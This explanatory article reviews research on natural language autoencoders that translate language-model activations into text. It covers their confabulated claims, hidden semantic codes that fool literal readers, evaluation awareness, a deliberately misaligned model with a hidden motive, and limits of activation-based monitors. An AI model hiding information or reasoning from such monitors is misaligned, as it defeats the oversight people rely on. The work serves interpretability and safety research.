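The verbalizer could also copy the text that the target model was reading. Such a description would be readable, but it would reveal nothing about the model beyond what the text already did. Existing NLAs sometimes quote whole sentences, but they cannot copy the full source text because it is longer than the description. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive tokens instead of one, its longest word-for-word match with the source rose from an average of 2.8 tokens to 11.2. Quotation alone can achieve much of the score, since a reconstructor they trained on only the last 12 tokens of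 the source reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system.

### Paraphrasing, shuffling and translating

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden encodings by rewriting finished descriptions and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French should disrupt a code based on exact wording, and shuffling its points should disrupt one based on their order. All three changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

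Condensing the description to two or three sentences did much more damage, as did removing contradictory statements to make it coherent. The damage may also have grown late in training. Either a hidden code or ordinary loss of content would explain this. A summary that keeps only three of a description's ten useful points gives the reconstructor less to work with, whether or not the original contained a code.

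Independent tests on an openly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B support the paraphrase result. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had another model reword the descriptions. The resulting loss was 2.1% of the loss from substituting a description of a different conversation. The rewriter was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, so it might have preserved some of the verbalizer's habits. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were hidden. In these NLAs, most of the information seems to lie in the general meaning of the words and little in the choice between synonyms.

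### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five evaluations with known answers. Another model read only the descriptions and had to infer, for example, what kind of text the target had been reading, or whether the options marked in a quiz were correct. Scores improved as FVE rose for all three Claude models in the study. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in text classification with Claude Opus 4.6. A model with access to the source text would also do well on these tests, so they do not show that an NLA reveals anything otherwise hidden.

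Bazzani and Mossing have stronger evidence of that. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age group of a blogger. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. Its activations apparently contained information it could not report when asked directly.

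Steering experiments tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the target model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and calculated

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

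They then added a multiple of Δ to the target model's activation. When the multiple was large enough, Opus stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

The result suggests that the reconstructor gives "rabbit" and "mouse" something like their usual meanings. However, adding a mouse direction might make the word "mouse" more likely without revealing a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector.

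Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a new instruction. The experiment then shows that the activation influences the choice, but not whether it represents a belief, the task instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. (The behaviour was also fragile, and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.)

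The same disagreement applies to descriptions that suggest a model knows it is being tested. By the NLA's measure, Opus 4.6 showed such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users shared for training. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same pattern as one representing "I am being tested".

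The most practical evidence comes from investigations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it began to answer. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left untranslated, and they later found such examples. In a separate exercise, an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

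### False claims and worsening prose

An informative description can still be mostly wrong. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was right about themes 64% of the time, but about named people and things only 28% of the time and about details 24%. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Over training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the quality of the writing declined steadily. Training might have been expected to remove false claims, because deleting one hurt reconstruction less, on average, than deleting a true one.

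Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, got a worse result when they trained NLAs on three open models. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. But the descriptions also became better at separating closely related texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice.

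They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a reader model given only the description could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

One of their examples suggests how both can be true. The source text gives a musician's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contains "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the text gives someone's real name, and the last two resemble "Grizzell" in spelling. A reconstructor could use both clues, but a person looking for the musician's name would be misled.

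### Starting from false descriptions

If training does not remove false claims, the warm start may matter a great deal. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which two researchers changed the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. They used Anthropic's code and Qwen2.5-7B, but 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below Anthropic's 0.75.

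In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer added this sentence to each description, but it stopped completely within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the total. In another version, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 200.

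The information objective explains this well. A sentence that appears in every description, like a label that never varies, carries no information. It also takes up some of the 150 available tokens, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward by using them for something that varies.

False statements can vary with the activation. In the most revealing version, Claude had to make every statement in its summaries false but related to the text. For example, it wrote that a workshop on Latin American textile art traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the finished NLAs' claims on 1,000 new texts. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, because nobody knows what the model's internal reasoning is.

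| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made plausible claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false version only slightly more plausible and the normal version considerably less plausible. The false version may have improved so little partly because the KL penalty keeps each verbalizer close to its warm start, and the false version's warm start produced false descriptions.

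One of the researchers' two explanations for how an almost entirely false description can support good reconstruction is that a few true fragments may account for most of it. Even when Claude tried to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the description's final paragraph, which describes the last token, matters far more to reconstruction than the other two. The researchers trained another NLA on summaries containing only this paragraph, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

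Alternatively, the false claims may be informative because they follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent a fishing village when the text is about crafts and a grain harvest when it is about food, the reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the invented detail.

The last-paragraph experiment shows that the first explanation could account for most of the score, but it does not rule out the second. Both could contribute, with the quotation identifying the last token and the false claims supplying the general subject.

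This was a small experiment on an old model. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes far more accurate claims than either version with an FVE of only 0.61, another sign that better reconstruction doesn't always come with greater accuracy. The experiment also gives no reason to think a larger model would correct a false warm start, because the objective would still not reward correction.

### What paraphrasing cannot detect

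Paraphrase tests are poorly suited to finding descriptions that are false in a consistent way. Suppose an NLA always describes texts about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa. Rewording "a text about cats" as "a passage on felines", or translating it into French, hardly changes FVE, because the reconstructor has learned to associate all these versions with dogs. The NLA therefore passes the test. Swapping dogs and cats is invertible, so the descriptions carry as much information as correct ones would, even though they would always mislead a person who took them literally.

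This encoding is hidden in the description's meaning instead of its wording. It creates a steganographic gap because the reconstructor recovers the topic from the description and an ordinary reader does not, even though every sentence is clear.

Dingeto tested for such codes by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If it became worse, the reconstructor was relying on that claim, and if the original claim was also false, its wording must have been serving as a code. To know for certain which claims were true, Dingeto trained small models on stories and market scenes built from templates. All five standard NLA runs developed these codes. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet read, so the activation could not have contained it.

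Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the coded parts of the descriptions, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected reconstruction. This swap is a better test than paraphrasing because an independent reconstructor cannot learn the private meaning. It would also help to explain the Qwen result. If a normally trained reconstructor could use the descriptions from the false version, true fragments in them would probably be what makes reconstruction possible. If FVE collapsed, the false version must have developed its own conventions.

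Dingeto found a different problem in the released Qwen NLA. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% noticeably affected reconstruction when changed. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses many claims that do matter, but most of the specific details seem closer to filler than to a code. They have little effect on the reward, so training puts little pressure on the model to correct them.

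Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion by using the reconstructor as a judge. It ranked the right description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original above a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points; chance is 50%). Training had never required it to tell these apart. However, the test relies on the original description being true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA were unsupported or contradicted, so many of these comparisons may have been between two false claims.

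### Attempts to make the descriptions truer

Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description for accuracy against the source text, and added that score to the reconstruction reward. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, mainly because its descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event offering Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting", which is safer but less useful.

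Adding the accuracy reward only for the last 50 of 550 rounds worked better. Claims became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. The NLA kept most of its other abilities, but it became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. A judge can check only claims about the text, so this reward cannot establish whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

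Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model solved mathematics problems and about when a book was written. They suggest that the verbalizer was replacing information that helps an investigator with information that helps the reconstructor.

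Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. With activations of length 1, the smallest possible average error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Two descriptions with the same average therefore earn the same reward, even if one is more informative. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that means "east or west" provides 1 bit of information, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best possible error is 2 with or without the description.

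Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" earns a reward because it rules out north. The table compares the NLAs after training.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Text classification, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
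|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced false claims without making the descriptions less informative about the kind of text, but most claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours whatever predicts the activation, which can include false statements that follow a pattern.

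Dingeto's proposed method, RECAP, also trains the target model, adding simple classifiers that must read chosen facts from its activations during training. With the small template models, new NLAs then reported those facts almost perfectly and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, new NLAs reported the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. A separately trained classifier could still read those facts reliably, so it could catch many of the false reports. Like the x-y prior in robotics, RECAP requires someone to decide in advance which facts matter.

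### How Anthropic uses the descriptions

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes, not for individual claims, and confirming any finding with another method. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of tokens for each activation they describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

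Demand for such tools is growing despite these problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so monitoring what it writes may miss more. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
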